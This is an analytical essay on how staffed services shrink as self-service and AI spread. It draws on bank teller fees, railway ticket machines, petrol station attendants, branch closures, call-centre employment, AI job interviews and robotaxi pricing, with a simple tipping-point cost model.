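The discount and the charge were both €10, and both left the telephone line open, but the charge caused far more resentment. Resentment of the charge did not differ reliably from resentment of closing the line outright. Customers may have understood the charge as an order to stop using the telephone line. But resentment is a poor measure of compulsion, since a customer who is furious about the charge can still pay €10 and speak to someone. Bank staff also answered the chat in the new service, so the experiment tested the loss of a familiar way of reaching people, not the loss of all human contact.

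Petrol prices show how a mild incentive can grow. In South Korea, each station is either full-service or self-service. Kim (2019), in *Changing Market Structure and Evolving Ways to Compete*, found that self-service stations in Seoul charged about 5% less on average between 2010 and 2015, all else equal. The gap between the average prices of the two kinds of station grew from 2% in 2010 to 8% in 2015. On a purchase of about $50, the extra cost of full service rose from roughly $1 to $4. A driver willing to pay up to $2 extra to stay in the car would choose full service in 2010 and self-service in 2015.

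But part of the wider price gap came from extras that some full-service stations had begun to include, such as coffee, a car wash or even a nail salon. The falling number of full-service stations explained very little of the increase.

A charge for dealing with an employee is easier to recognise as pressure to use self-service. Buell and colleagues report that by 2003 American Airlines charged more for an upgrade by telephone than through self-service, and the brokerage Charles Schwab charged twice as much for a telephone trade as for an online one. Hewlett-Packard charged $25 to $30 for telephone support, while its online help was free.

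### A $3 fee to see a teller

The best-known case is First Chicago, a bank that in 1995 began charging some customers $3 to see a teller. The fee applied only after four to six free visits a month, depending on the account. American Banker reported that the bank also made its cash machines free to use and dropped its fee for deposits at them, so it combined a reward with a charge.

Behaviour changed quickly. Deposits at cash machines had doubled since the fee began, according to a bank spokeswoman quoted in American Banker's *Trying to Strike Happy Pricing Balance*. This doesn't show how much of the change was due to the fee and how much to free deposits, and people who used to deposit money at the counter may still have preferred to.

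Competitors used the fee to attract customers. A rival, MidCity, advertised its free tellers, according to American Banker's *Small Banks Have a Blast with 1st Chicago Teller Fees*. Other banks handed customers $3 after a transaction, according to the Associated Press' *Bank One drops $3 teller fees at its Chicago-area branches*, and some paid people to switch. In 1996, First Chicago NBD halved the fee on most of its accounts and introduced a current account without one, as American Banker's *First Chicago NBD to Cut Its Controversial Teller Fee on Most Accounts* reported. Its cheapest account kept the full $3 until December 2002, when its successor, Bank One, abolished that charge too, which affected more than 400,000 customers according to ATM Marketplace's *Bank One eliminates teller fee, acknowledges importance of the branch* (2002). Rivals were building new branches in Chicago at the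 time, and Bank One's head of retail banking admitted, "We've been presumptuous about our market share here."

The fee may still have made money. Consumerist's *How Companies Make Money Pissing You Off* quotes a book by Bob Sullivan, which says that the bank's profit rose by 28% and that the share of its customers who earned it an adequate return rose from 33% to 45%. Sullivan attributes this to customers with small accounts leaving. Even if every profitable customer stayed, more than a quarter of all customers would have had to leave for departures alone to raise the share that much. It seems more likely that many who stayed also became cheaper to serve or paid more in fees. Profit could also have risen for unrelated reasons.

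The reversal depended on other banks still offering free tellers. If every bank in Chicago had copied the fee, customers could not have avoided it by switching. It probably also helped that First Chicago had pushed people toward cash machines, which Buell and colleagues later classed as easy to give up. A customer with twenty payees stored on the bank's website would have had more to lose by leaving.

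Longer queues can have the same effect as a fee. If a customer's time is valued at $0.30 a minute, ten extra minutes in line are equivalent to the $3 fee First Chicago charged. But with a queue, competitors have no published price to ridicule, and the bank can blame the wait on a busy day.

### When the machine is the only option

*De invloed van gedwongen gebruik van technology-based self-service* (Reinders, Dabholkar and Frambach, 2011) describes an experiment conducted when smaller Dutch railway stations already sold tickets only by machine. Working with the national railway, the researchers approached 4,000 of its customers and received 1,150 usable responses. They randomly assigned each person to one of two tasks, buying a ticket or getting travel information, and then to one of eight scenarios.

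Four of the scenarios gave people only one option, either a machine at the station or the internet, with or without an employee to fall back on. Three others let them choose between machine and counter, internet and counter, or machine and internet. The last offered all three. Participants then rated their attitude to the self-service and to the railway, and how likely they were to switch to another form of transport, on scales from 1 to 7.

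| Buying a ticket (average, 1 to 7) | No choice | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the self-service | 2.67 | 3.55 | 3.78 |
| Attitude to the railway | 3.14 | 4.36 | 5.04 |
| Intention to switch transport | 3.99 | 2.59 | 2.52 |

The results for travel information were similar, although forced use increased the intention to switch by less. Most of the benefit came from having a second option. Adding a third option improved only the attitude to the railway, and only among people buying tickets.

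More surprisingly, including a person in one of the two options made no detectable difference. People who could choose between a station machine and the internet reacted much like those who could choose between a machine and the counter. This suggests that much of the resentment came from having no choice rather than no employee. A provider could therefore remove its staff and avoid a lot of anger by offering two self-service options. Some customers would still be unable to use either, and an average attitude score could easily fail to show this.

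Keeping an employee available helped only partly. Among people forced to use self-service to buy a ticket, the average attitude to self-service was 2.48 without an employee to fall back on and 2.89 with one. The average attitude to the railway rose from 2.66 to 3.73. Having an employee available closed about two-fifths of the gap in attitudes to self-service between these people and those who had two options, and about three-fifths of the gap in attitudes to the railway. For travel information, the figures were about two-fifths and a half. *Consequences of Forcing Consumers to Use Technology-Based Self-Service* (2008), the English version, says in its abstract that the fall-back "offsets" the negative consequences, which is too strong if it means that they disappear.

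These were reactions to a description of a service. It is easier to say you would stop taking the train than to find another way to work, so the intention to switch probably overstates how many people would leave. *Attitudes to forced adoption of new technologies in public transportation services* (Cserdi and Kenesei, 2021) studied a public transport company that had actually closed its ticket counters and left passengers with vending machines. Surveyed passengers accepted forced use more readily if they thought the machines worked well and were easy to use, and those who accepted it were more satisfied with the company. Oddly, passengers with a greater need for interaction were also more accepting, although at the airport described earlier this need affected whether passengers chose the kiosk or the counter. A survey of passengers is likely to miss people who stopped travelling because of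 the closure.

### Whether resentment fades

If people resent a machine mainly because it is unfamiliar, practice should help. The transport survey gives this some support, since a machine usually seems easier after a few uses. In the Dutch railway experiment, people with more experience of self-service in general rated the railway's version about 0.2 points higher than people with less experience. But having no choice lowered attitudes by 0.8 to 0.9 points compared with having two options, so experience offset only about a quarter of that drop. Experience also made no reliable difference to what people thought of the railway.

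Trampe and colleagues found that even people who already contacted their bank only online objected to the closure of the telephone line. Their average resentment was 5.02 when the line closed and 3.70 when it stayed open, compared with 5.91 and 3.12 among people who used only the telephone. The groups were small, with between 14 and 29 people in each. Still, the online users were annoyed even though they had little new to learn, which suggests that practice may make a machine easier to use without removing the feeling that the firm took something away.

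Both experiments recorded what people felt soon after reading about a change, so neither can show how they would feel a year later. Scherer and colleagues followed customers over time and found that the link between the mix of service and the chance of leaving weakened. People may have become used to the arrangement, or those it suited least may have left early, making the remaining customers seem more content even though nobody had changed their mind. This is another reason to be careful with satisfaction surveys taken long after a counter has closed.

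To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to question the same customers before a closure, soon after it, and a year or two later, including those who left. They would also have to ask whether customers still wanted the counter back, because people can stop being angry and still prefer it. First Chicago's experience suggests that a grievance can last when customers have somewhere else to go. More than seven years after the fee began, and six years after the bank had cut it for most accounts, Bank One was still trying to win back disgruntled customers.

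## How the staffed option shrinks

First Chicago could drop its fee because it still had tellers. Once most customers have moved to a machine, a firm may conclude that staff cost more than they bring in from the customers who still need or prefer them. Each departure also leaves fewer people to share the cost of staff, which can raise the price and drive out customers who would have stayed at the old one.

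### A model with a tipping point

Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers a day and spends $800 a day on staff, regardless of how many customers use them. That is $0.80 per customer. If the shop recovers this money only from customers who use the staff, each of them has to pay $0.80/*s*, where *s* is the share of customers who do. They each pay $0.80 if everybody uses the staff, $1.60 if half do and $8 if a tenth do.

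Customers differ in how much extra they would pay to deal with a person instead of the machine. Suppose these values range evenly from $0 to $6. A charge of $1.50 then drives away the quarter of customers who value the staff at less than that. In general, a charge of *c* leaves a share of 1 − *c*/6. Since *c* is 0.80/*s*, use settles only where

*s* = 1 − 0.80/(6*s*)

Multiplying both sides by *s* gives *s*² − *s* + 0.133 = 0, which has two solutions, about 0.84 and 0.16.

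When 84% of customers use the staffed option, small drops in use reverse themselves. If use falls to 70%, the charge is $1.14, and 81% of customers value the staff at more than that, so some come back. The tipping point is 16%. Below it, the staffed option loses users until it disappears. At 15%, for example, the charge is $5.33, which only 11% of customers will pay, and spreading the cost over that 11% would raise the charge to $7.20, more than anyone would pay. A shop at 84% is far from the tipping point, but a long closure could push it below 16% if most customers got used to the machine in the meantime and the shop then based its charge on the few who came back.

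People would pay less to avoid a better machine. If the highest value is *V* instead of $6, the equation becomes *s*² − *s* + 0.80/*V* = 0. This has a solution only if 1 − 3.20/*V* is zero or more, so *V* must be at least $3.20.

| Most that anyone would pay extra for staff | Share using staff | Charge per user | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | 84% | $0.95 | 16% |
| $5.00 | 80% | $1.00 | 20% |
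| $4.00 | 72% | $1.11 | 28% |
| $3.50 | 65% | $1.24 | 35% |
| $3.20 | 50% | $1.60 | 50% |
| $3.00 | None | – | – |

The decline is slow at first and then sudden. As *V* falls from $6 to $3.50, the shop loses fewer than a quarter of its staffed customers. If *V* then falls to $3 and the shop starts with half its customers using staff, repeated price rises reduce that share to 47%, 43%, 38%, 29%, 9% and then zero. A manager watching the early figures would have little reason to expect the drop to 9% and then zero.

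A shop may drop its staff even when customers value them at more than they cost. At a *V* of $3, two-thirds of customers would pay more than $1 to deal with a person, and the average customer would pay $1.50, nearly twice the staff's cost of $0.80 per customer. But no single charge covers that cost. The most the shop can raise is $0.75 per customer, by charging $1.50, which half its customers will pay.

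These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on assuming that staff cost the same however few people use them. If the shop could cut staff in exact proportion to use, so that each person served cost $0.80, the charge would never rise, and 73% of customers would still choose staff at a *V* of $3. Most real services fall between these two extremes. A supermarket can go from ten cashiers to five, but a village bank with one teller can't halve its staff, so the tipping point should matter most at small sites.

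Many firms also don't charge extra for staff. A supermarket usually spreads the cost of its cashiers over everyone's prices, so shoppers who scan their own goods help pay for those who don't, and the remaining cashier users face no rising charge. However, a rival without cashiers could undercut the shop by $0.80 a customer, so this cross-subsidy lasts only as long as competition and the shop's managers allow. Shoppers at the machines also benefit from the staff, because a machine is less risky to use when an employee is nearby to fix it. The model leaves out this benefit, and a shop would also miss it if it judged its staff only by the people they served directly.

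The amount customers would pay for staffed service may also be spread unevenly. If a tenth of them would pay $10 to be served by a person, the firm could charge them $8 each and keep a premium service for them alone. The Seoul petrol stations that added coffee and nail salons to full service seem to have been looking for such customers. Finally, a law can keep staff in place regardless of cost, as New Jersey's ban on self-service pumps does.

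### How petrol stations lost their attendants

American petrol stations went through most of this change in twenty years. In the census figures that Basker and colleagues compiled, 8% of stations offered some self-service in 1972, 38% in 1977, 59% in 1982 and 80% in 1992. (Their text gives the period as 1972 to 1997, but the table has no self-service figure for 1997.) About 30% of the stations in their sample had both full-service and self-service pumps, and drivers could choose between them.

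A gas station has to pay an attendant whether or not a car arrives, so the cost doesn't fall when fewer drivers use the service. By the paper's estimates, an average pump was busy for about two hours a day. With self-service, a station selling 700,000 gallons a year needed three attendants instead of four.

Drivers who kept using full service paid far more extra than stations saved in wages by converting pumps to self-service. In 1982 full service cost about 7% more nationally, or 11 cents a gallon in 1992 dollars. That is about $1.15 on an average fill of 10.5 gallons. Converting a typical pump saved about $1,680 a year in wages, or 19 cents a fill. Part of the difference may be the cost of attendants waiting for cars, which the wage estimate leaves out. Basker and colleagues also suggest that stations charged more because the drivers who still wanted full service were willing to pay. Because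 full service had nearly disappeared by the early 1990s, they infer that stations could not keep charging this much for it.

The model also predicts that the extra charge for full service will rise as users leave, but the evidence for this is weak. In 1987, full service cost 6% to 10% more in four Massachusetts counties, close to the national figure of 7% in 1982. The price gap widened in Seoul, but mostly for other reasons. National figures also show self-service growing smoothly, though thousands of stations tipping at different times could produce the same pattern. The petrol record therefore supports the model's predicted outcome more than its proposed mechanism.

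Fuel prices and cars were also changing. After the oil shocks of 1974 and 1979, crude oil peaked in 1981 at more than four times its 1972 price, adjusted for inflation. Drivers with bigger fuel bills had more reason to save a few cents a gallon. Attendants also became less useful, because newer cars needed fewer oil changes and checks, and in the 1980s they began to have warning lights for low oil. In the model, higher fuel bills and less useful attendants would both reduce the extra amount that drivers would pay for an attendant.

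Wages help explain where self-service spread. When a state's minimum wage was 10% higher, the share of pumps set to self-service at its stations was about five percentage points higher, even after the researchers compared each station with itself over time. But wages can't explain the national trend well, because the federal minimum fell from $5.39 an hour in 1977 to $4.25 in 1992, in 1992 dollars, while the share of stations offering self-service doubled. Customer learning probably contributed too. A driver who has filled up at one station can do it at any other, so every conversion made the next one easier. Basker and colleagues think this effect is likely important, but they did not measure it.

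As attendants became less common, employment at places selling petrol, including convenience stores, rose from about 721,000 people in 1977 to 922,000 in 1997, because stations became larger, stayed open longer and added shops. But hiring more cashiers did not help customers who wanted someone to fill the tank. Between 1979 and 1992, the share of petrol station workers who described themselves as attendants fell from 46% to 27% nationally. In New Jersey and Oregon, which both banned self-service, it rose from 43% to 60%, though the sample was small.

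Some Dutch stations have removed the cashier as well. *The Impact of Process Innovation on Prices* (Soetevent and Bružikas, 2017) reports that full service disappeared in the Netherlands in the 1970s and 1980s, and that station owners now commonly use the term to mean a self-service station with a well-stocked shop. Shell tried bringing back an attendant at one station in 2011, but the idea did not spread. Stations with no staff at all, where drivers pay by card at the pump, grew from 12% of the market in late 2005 to 25% in early 2011. When a station went unstaffed, its prices fell by 1.0% to 2.1% and stayed lower, so drivers got some of the savings.

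In 2012, more than 60% of fuel stations in Denmark and Sweden were unstaffed, compared with less than 1% in Italy and Hungary. The same pumps and bank cards were presumably available in all four countries, so technology alone does not decide how far staffing falls.

### Cash machines, phones and tellers

Bank tellers are a popular example of workers who survived a machine built to replace them. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) explains that cash machines made a branch cheaper to run. The average urban branch in the United States needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Banks responded by opening more branches to win market share, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial products.

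The two changes almost cancel out: 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93, or about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches. This supports Bessen's claim that the jobs did not disappear. Deregulation in the same period also let banks open more branches, so cash machines were not the only cause of the increase.

A machine that does part of the job can keep the staffed option available by making it cheaper. In the model, replacing 20 tellers with 13 would cut the cost of staff from $0.80 to $0.52 per customer. The staffed option could then remain available as long as somebody would pay $2.08 extra for it, instead of $3.20. At a *V* of $3, where the staffed option had previously disappeared, 78% of customers would now use it.

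Oks (2026) argues in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that mobile banking gave customers much less reason to visit a branch, whereas cash machines took over some tasks while banking still revolved around branches. Customers can check a balance or deposit a cheque on a phone at home, and a teller can't build a relationship with a customer who never comes in. By Oks's count, the United States had 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Bank of America closed about 40% of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

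Other counts also show a decline since 2010, but their numbers differ. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* profile gives 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, including part-time ones, and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, by Kiernan, puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30%, which implies about 490,000 jobs in 2010. The University of Michigan's Ford School gives about 600,000 for 2010 and just under 300,000 for 1970. If its 1970 figure is comparable with the official one for 2025, there are slightly more tellers now than when the cash machine arrived, not far fewer, as Oks writes, although the economy is also much larger.

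The fall in teller numbers also overstates the decline in human service. Kiernan describes banks replacing tellers with "universal bankers", who can discuss loans and sell products as well as handle routine transactions. Advertised teller jobs have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010, but universal bankers now do some of that work. Bessen was right that the relationship side of the teller's job would grow, though that growth has partly been in the universal banker role.

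Branch numbers give firmer support to Oks. Adams and Sherlund (2025), in *Where's The Bank?*, report that American branches peaked at about 99,500 shortly after the 2008 financial crisis and fell to 76,742 by 2024. The timing fits mobile banking, but it also fits bank mergers and the loss of profitable business in shrinking towns. Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption*, isolated the effect of phones using the gradual arrival of 3G, the mobile network that made phone banking practical. Once 3G fully covered a county, its branch count fell by 1.4%. A county's economy could have driven both changes, so they also used the frequency of lightning, which makes networks expensive to maintain, to predict where 3G would arrive late. They reached the same conclusion.

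That is good evidence that mobile banking leads banks to close branches, but 1.4% is small next to the 19% fall between 2014 and 2024. The method compares counties with and without 3G, so it would miss a bank's decision to close branches nationwide. It also measures an early version of mobile banking, which has since improved. *The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) finds that the pandemic sped up closures by making customers more reliant on digital banking. Net closures ran at 200 a month through much of 2021 and 2022, compared with roughly 50 a month in 2024, according to NCRC's *Bank Branch Closures Slow, But Shifting Demographics Cloud the Picture*.

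The decline has recently stopped, at least for now. NCRC's *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* (2026) counts 261 openings and 248 closings between April and June, the third straight quarter of net growth and the first such run since 2009. The gain of 13 branches is tiny, and Florida and Texas account for roughly half of the growth across the South. Still, it suggests that phones have not removed every reason to have a branch. Branches inside supermarkets and other shops, which mostly handled routine transactions, are still closing everywhere, with 96 closings and 19 openings over five quarters. The new branches are mainly full-service ones in fast-growing cities, and they give customers a place to discuss their finances in private.

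Whether a branch survives therefore depends partly on how much the bank earns from its customers. Narayanan and colleagues find that banks keep branches where depositors are less likely to move their money for a better interest rate, because banks can pay these depositors less. The depositors aren't charged a fee for using a teller, but they pay for the branch indirectly by earning less interest.

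### The people who still need a branch

Few Americans now depend on tellers alone. Adams and Sherlund cite these figures from a national household survey:

| Share of households | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Used a teller at all | 78.8% | 67.9% |
| Used a teller as their main way to bank | 33.3% | 15.1% |
| Used only tellers | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Used mobile banking as their main way to bank | 5.5% | 48.3% |

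Most households still see a teller sometimes, so the 3.6% who use only tellers are a poor measure of how many people would miss the staff. A closure is most serious for that 3.6%, though, and a bank that looked only at its average customer could easily overlook them.

On average, closures have not made branches much harder to reach. Adams and Sherlund measured the distance from homes to the nearest branch using census blocks, which are much smaller than the areas most earlier studies used. Between 2014 and 2024, the average distance grew by 0.02 to 0.28 miles, depending on how densely populated the area was. Many closed branches were near another one. The share of households without a bank account also fell, from 8.2% in 2011 to 4.2% in 2023. Only 2.5% of the households without an account in 2023 gave an inconvenient branch location as the main reason.

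These averages include the people who gained from mobile banking. Jiang and colleagues found that the arrival of 3G made people under 45 about 25% less likely to be unbanked (having no account) or underbanked (having an account but still relying on costlier services such as payday lenders). It made people over 45 about 13% more likely to be in one of these groups. Among households with incomes below $30,000, the unbanked or underbanked share fell by nearly 45% for younger people and rose by more than 31% for older ones, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

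Older savers could lose even if their own branch stayed open. Banks with few branches for their size closed some and competed on price, while banks that relied more on branches paid savers less interest and charged borrowers more. They could do this because customers who wanted a branch had fewer places to go. The charge in the model also rises, but there it rises because fewer people share a fixed cost, and here because competition weakens. Jiang and colleagues estimate that older savers lost the equivalent of 7 cents for every dollar deposited, while younger ones gained about 1 cent. Those figures depend on a detailed model of how people choose banks, so the direction is more reliable than the amounts.

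Changes in lending also hurt the remaining branch users, even though they may never have borrowed. The same researchers calculate that older savers would have been no worse off if digital banking had improved only for deposits. The harm came as borrowers, who are younger on average, moved to their phones. Branches then earned less from lending, and banks closed branches that savers also relied on. Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2026) conclude in *Bank competition amid digital disruption*, the published version of the study, that subsidising older savers to adopt digital banking would be a cost-effective way to reduce the gap. The subsidy would do less for people who can't use a phone or who want to talk to a teller.

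When a bank branch closes, small businesses can lose access to loans that a website doesn't replace. A study described by the World Economic Forum (2016) found that when banks closed branches after merging, the number of small-business loans in the surrounding area fell by 13% for more than eight years, mostly in low-income and majority-minority neighbourhoods. Lending can fall even if other branches remain nearby, probably because a loan officer who has known a shopkeeper for years has information that a new lender can't get from the accounts. Since mergers caused these closures, the study is better evidence of what happens after a branch closes than of customers choosing to leave it.

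Older people are only slightly more likely than others to live in a banking desert, an area with no branch within a set distance. The Philadelphia Fed counts 2.4 million Americans aged 65 and over in such areas. That is about 4% of the age group, and estimates for the whole population are also around 4%. Another 2.1 million older people live in places that would become deserts if one more branch closed. But older people find it harder to manage without a branch. Of these 4.5 million, 1.5 million have a disability and more than 800,000 have no broadband.

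### Those who leave and those who complain

The economist Albert Hirschman described another way departures can hurt the people who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that customers of a declining service can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Those who care most about quality, and would complain most about a decline, are often the first to leave if they have a better alternative. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who might have forced it to improve had switched to road transport.

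Something similar could happen at a bank. The people who moved to mobile banking tended to be younger, richer and better educated, and such people are often good at getting a company's attention. Once they stop visiting the branch, they no longer notice when it cuts its hours or its queue doubles. The customers who still go there do notice, but they may be the ones the bank is least afraid of losing.

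But the parallel is imperfect, because most of these people are still customers of the bank and can complain about a closure. The experiment by Trampe and colleagues suggests that some online-only customers would want to. The studies of branch closures track branches, prices and accounts, not complaints, so they can't show whether banks closed counters sooner because these customers had stopped using them. Hirschman's argument also depends on the remaining users having nowhere else to go, but First Chicago's customers could leave, which put pressure on the bank that complaints alone might not have.

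### Call centres and AI

Call centres now provide the most direct evidence on whether AI is shrinking a staffed service. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the other 62 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

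The timing is consistent with AI being a cause, since chatbots that could hold a reasonable conversation became widely available about a year before the peak. Companies also have a strong financial incentive to use AI. According to *Where will call center workers go*, a call costs $2 to $10 when a person answers it and pennies when an AI agent does.

Offshoring is the main rival explanation for job losses in rich countries. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that the Philippine call-centre industry nearly doubled its workforce between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Meanwhile, large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home. AI may have contributed to offshoring, because better translation makes it easier to hire people who speak another language. Fortune (2026) cites earlier research in which automatic translation of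 eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. But offshoring alone can't explain a global fall in jobs, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila stays in the worldwide count.

Less dramatic causes could explain a good part of the fall, which was only 5.3% over less than three years. Firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic, and ordinary apps and websites have removed many of the reasons to call, much as mobile banking removed reasons to visit a branch.

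Managers' accounts suggest that AI has had a real but limited effect. Gibson (2026), in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, reports a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% said that their organisation had cut human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. If the organisations were all the same size and the others cut nobody because of AI, the total reduction would be 0.21 × 16.7% = 3.5%. That is close enough to the global decline of 5.3% to make AI a plausible major cause. The survey doesn't prove it, because the sample doesn't represent the world's call centres and managers may find it more flattering to credit AI for a cut than to blame poor sales.

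The tipping-point model fits phone support less well than it fits bank branches. One human agent can take calls from anywhere, and a firm can reduce its team one person at a time, so costs fall roughly in line with use. That should let a small human team survive long after most customers have switched to AI. Customers also have less say in whether they switch. A firm can put a chatbot in front of every caller overnight, and the resulting drop in calls to people would be weak evidence of what callers wanted.

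Some firms have relied too heavily on AI and then turned back to people. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes how Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, after its chief executive acknowledged that it had relied too much on a chatbot to cut costs. Outside customer service, Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had performed worse than expected.

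It is hard to establish how often this happens. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. That figure includes companies that rehired nobody. The reversals came after disappointing results, so they may become rarer as AI improves. A firm whose chatbot resolves most complaints adequately has little reason to rehire, even if many callers would rather have spoken to a person.

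## When people choose AI over a person

Call-centre records can't show how many callers wanted a person, so better evidence comes from people who could choose between a person and an AI. For example, a recruitment firm let thousands of applicants for call-centre jobs choose between a human interviewer and an AI.

### Job interviews with an AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly divided 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. It assigned 13,557 to a human recruiter and 40,103 to an AI voice agent, which told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI. For the other 13,396, the applicant could choose between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide.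 In every group, a human recruiter then used the interview and a standardised test to decide whether to offer the job, and applicants knew this.

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. The firm tilted the choice slightly toward the AI. Most people applied remotely, and if they didn't respond to the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Someone already on the phone to the AI may have found it easiest to carry on. Among remote applicants, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who applied in person at a recruitment site, where a recruiter asked them. The in-person figure is still a large majority and is probably the better guide to what people wanted.

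Convenience is the obvious explanation, because the AI could interview people at any hour, including straight after the invitation. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the median wait for an interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a recruiter. But recruiters took longer to review interviews they hadn't conducted. The median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 with a recruiter, and the whole process took 22 days instead of 19. When applicants chose, they could see how long they would wait for the interview but not for the decision, so those who chose the AI to get a job sooner may well have waited longer for it.

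Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* also suggests that people may have chosen the AI because they believed it would be fairer or because its interview was more standardised. The experiment didn't test these reasons separately. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of people interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter, but the two groups rated overall fairness about the same. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey.

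General opinions about AI made only a modest difference. Among survey respondents who had a choice, 77% of those who expected AI to affect their own work for the better chose the AI interviewer, compared with 65% of those who expected it to affect their work for the worse.

When applicants were assigned to the AI without a choice, they ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI in about 5% of the transcripts. The AI broke down in another 7%. Since 22% of people with a choice preferred a recruiter, most who would have preferred one seem to have gone along with the AI when they had to, although some may have left without giving a reason. A firm that counted only open refusals would greatly underestimate how many people wanted a human.

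Choosing the AI doesn't seem to have hurt applicants' chances. The comparison below uses only the two groups that had no choice, so differences between people who like AI and people who dislike it can't explain the result.

| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
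| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The AI covered more of the guide's 14 topics, 6.8 on average against 5.5, which may have given recruiters more information. Of the recruiters surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised version of the paper, also finds no fall in the productivity of the people hired. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

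Applicants who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, for example 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in English, so employers could treat the choice as a sign of ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Reshidi, based on the same experiment, in which employers do this. In the model, weaker applicants do worse than they would if the firm assigned interviewers at random. Self-service has no obvious equivalent, because cashiers don't think less of shoppers who use the self-checkout.

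Other jobseekers have been much less willing to deal with machines. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned over 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs to different kinds of interview or to none. A recorded interview with no interviewer present cut the share who continued with their application by 53%, while a live online interview with a person cut it by 20%. The published figures imply that about 85% continued with no interview, 68% with a live one and 40% with a recorded one. A separate experiment suggested that people considered the recorded format less fair and expected more competition.

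A recorded interview is as convenient as the AI interview in the Philippines, since applicants can do either at midnight. If only convenience mattered, far more of the Americans should have continued. Perhaps people don't mind a machine as long as it answers them. But the applicants and jobs also differed between the two studies, and nobody in the American study could choose a format.

*AI-Enabled Job Markets* points to another possible limit. In this field experiment, 4,562 jobseekers were told that AI would match them with employers, that people would, or nothing about the method. Participation was about a quarter lower when jobseekers were told AI would do the matching. In the Philippines, AI asked the questions but a person judged the answers, which may have made the AI more acceptable. To test this, a firm would have to vary both who interviews and who decides in the same experiment.

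### Robotaxis and human drivers

Passengers in some American cities can now use a phone to order either a car with a driver or a self-driving robotaxi. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had opened its service in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Drivers are still plentiful in those cities, so choosing a robotaxi there is close to voluntary.

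Obi, an app that compares ride prices, simulated 94,348 ride requests around San Francisco between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026. The average fares come from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) and the average waits from Particle.news' *Tesla Undercuts on Robotaxi Price as Waymo Closes Gap*.

| Service | Average fare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (no driver) | $19.69 | 5.7 minutes |
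| Uber | $17.47 | 3.2 minutes |
| Lyft | $15.47 | 5.1 minutes |
| Tesla (with a safety monitor) | $8.17 | 15.3 minutes |

On average, a Waymo cost $2.22 more than an Uber and took 2.6 minutes longer to arrive. At the earlier rate of $0.30 a minute, the extra wait added $0.78, for a total disadvantage of $3.00. A passenger who chose Waymo must have valued something about the ride at $3 or more. That could be the absence of a driver, but it could also be the car, a belief that it is safer, or the novelty. For a passenger who would have tipped the Uber driver $2, the disadvantage was only about $1.

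These are averages, and many passengers faced a smaller gap. Sherwood News reports that Waymo's price premium had nearly disappeared on longer trips and that its waits outside busy periods were often similar to its rivals'. The gap was larger in 2025. In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released* says that Waymo cost 31% more than Uber on average and had the longest waits, yet 70% of people who had tried it preferred it to Uber or Lyft. People who try a new and more expensive service are more likely than others to enjoy it, so the share would be lower among passengers in general.

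Tesla's prices can be used to test how much passengers dislike waiting. A Tesla cost $9.30 less than an Uber but took 12 minutes longer to arrive, so the Uber was the better deal only for passengers who valued their time at more than about $46 an hour. But Tesla's low fares are weak evidence of how people choose between a machine and a person, because there was a human monitor in the car and Tesla had only about 156 cars in the area, compared with roughly 1,000 for Waymo.

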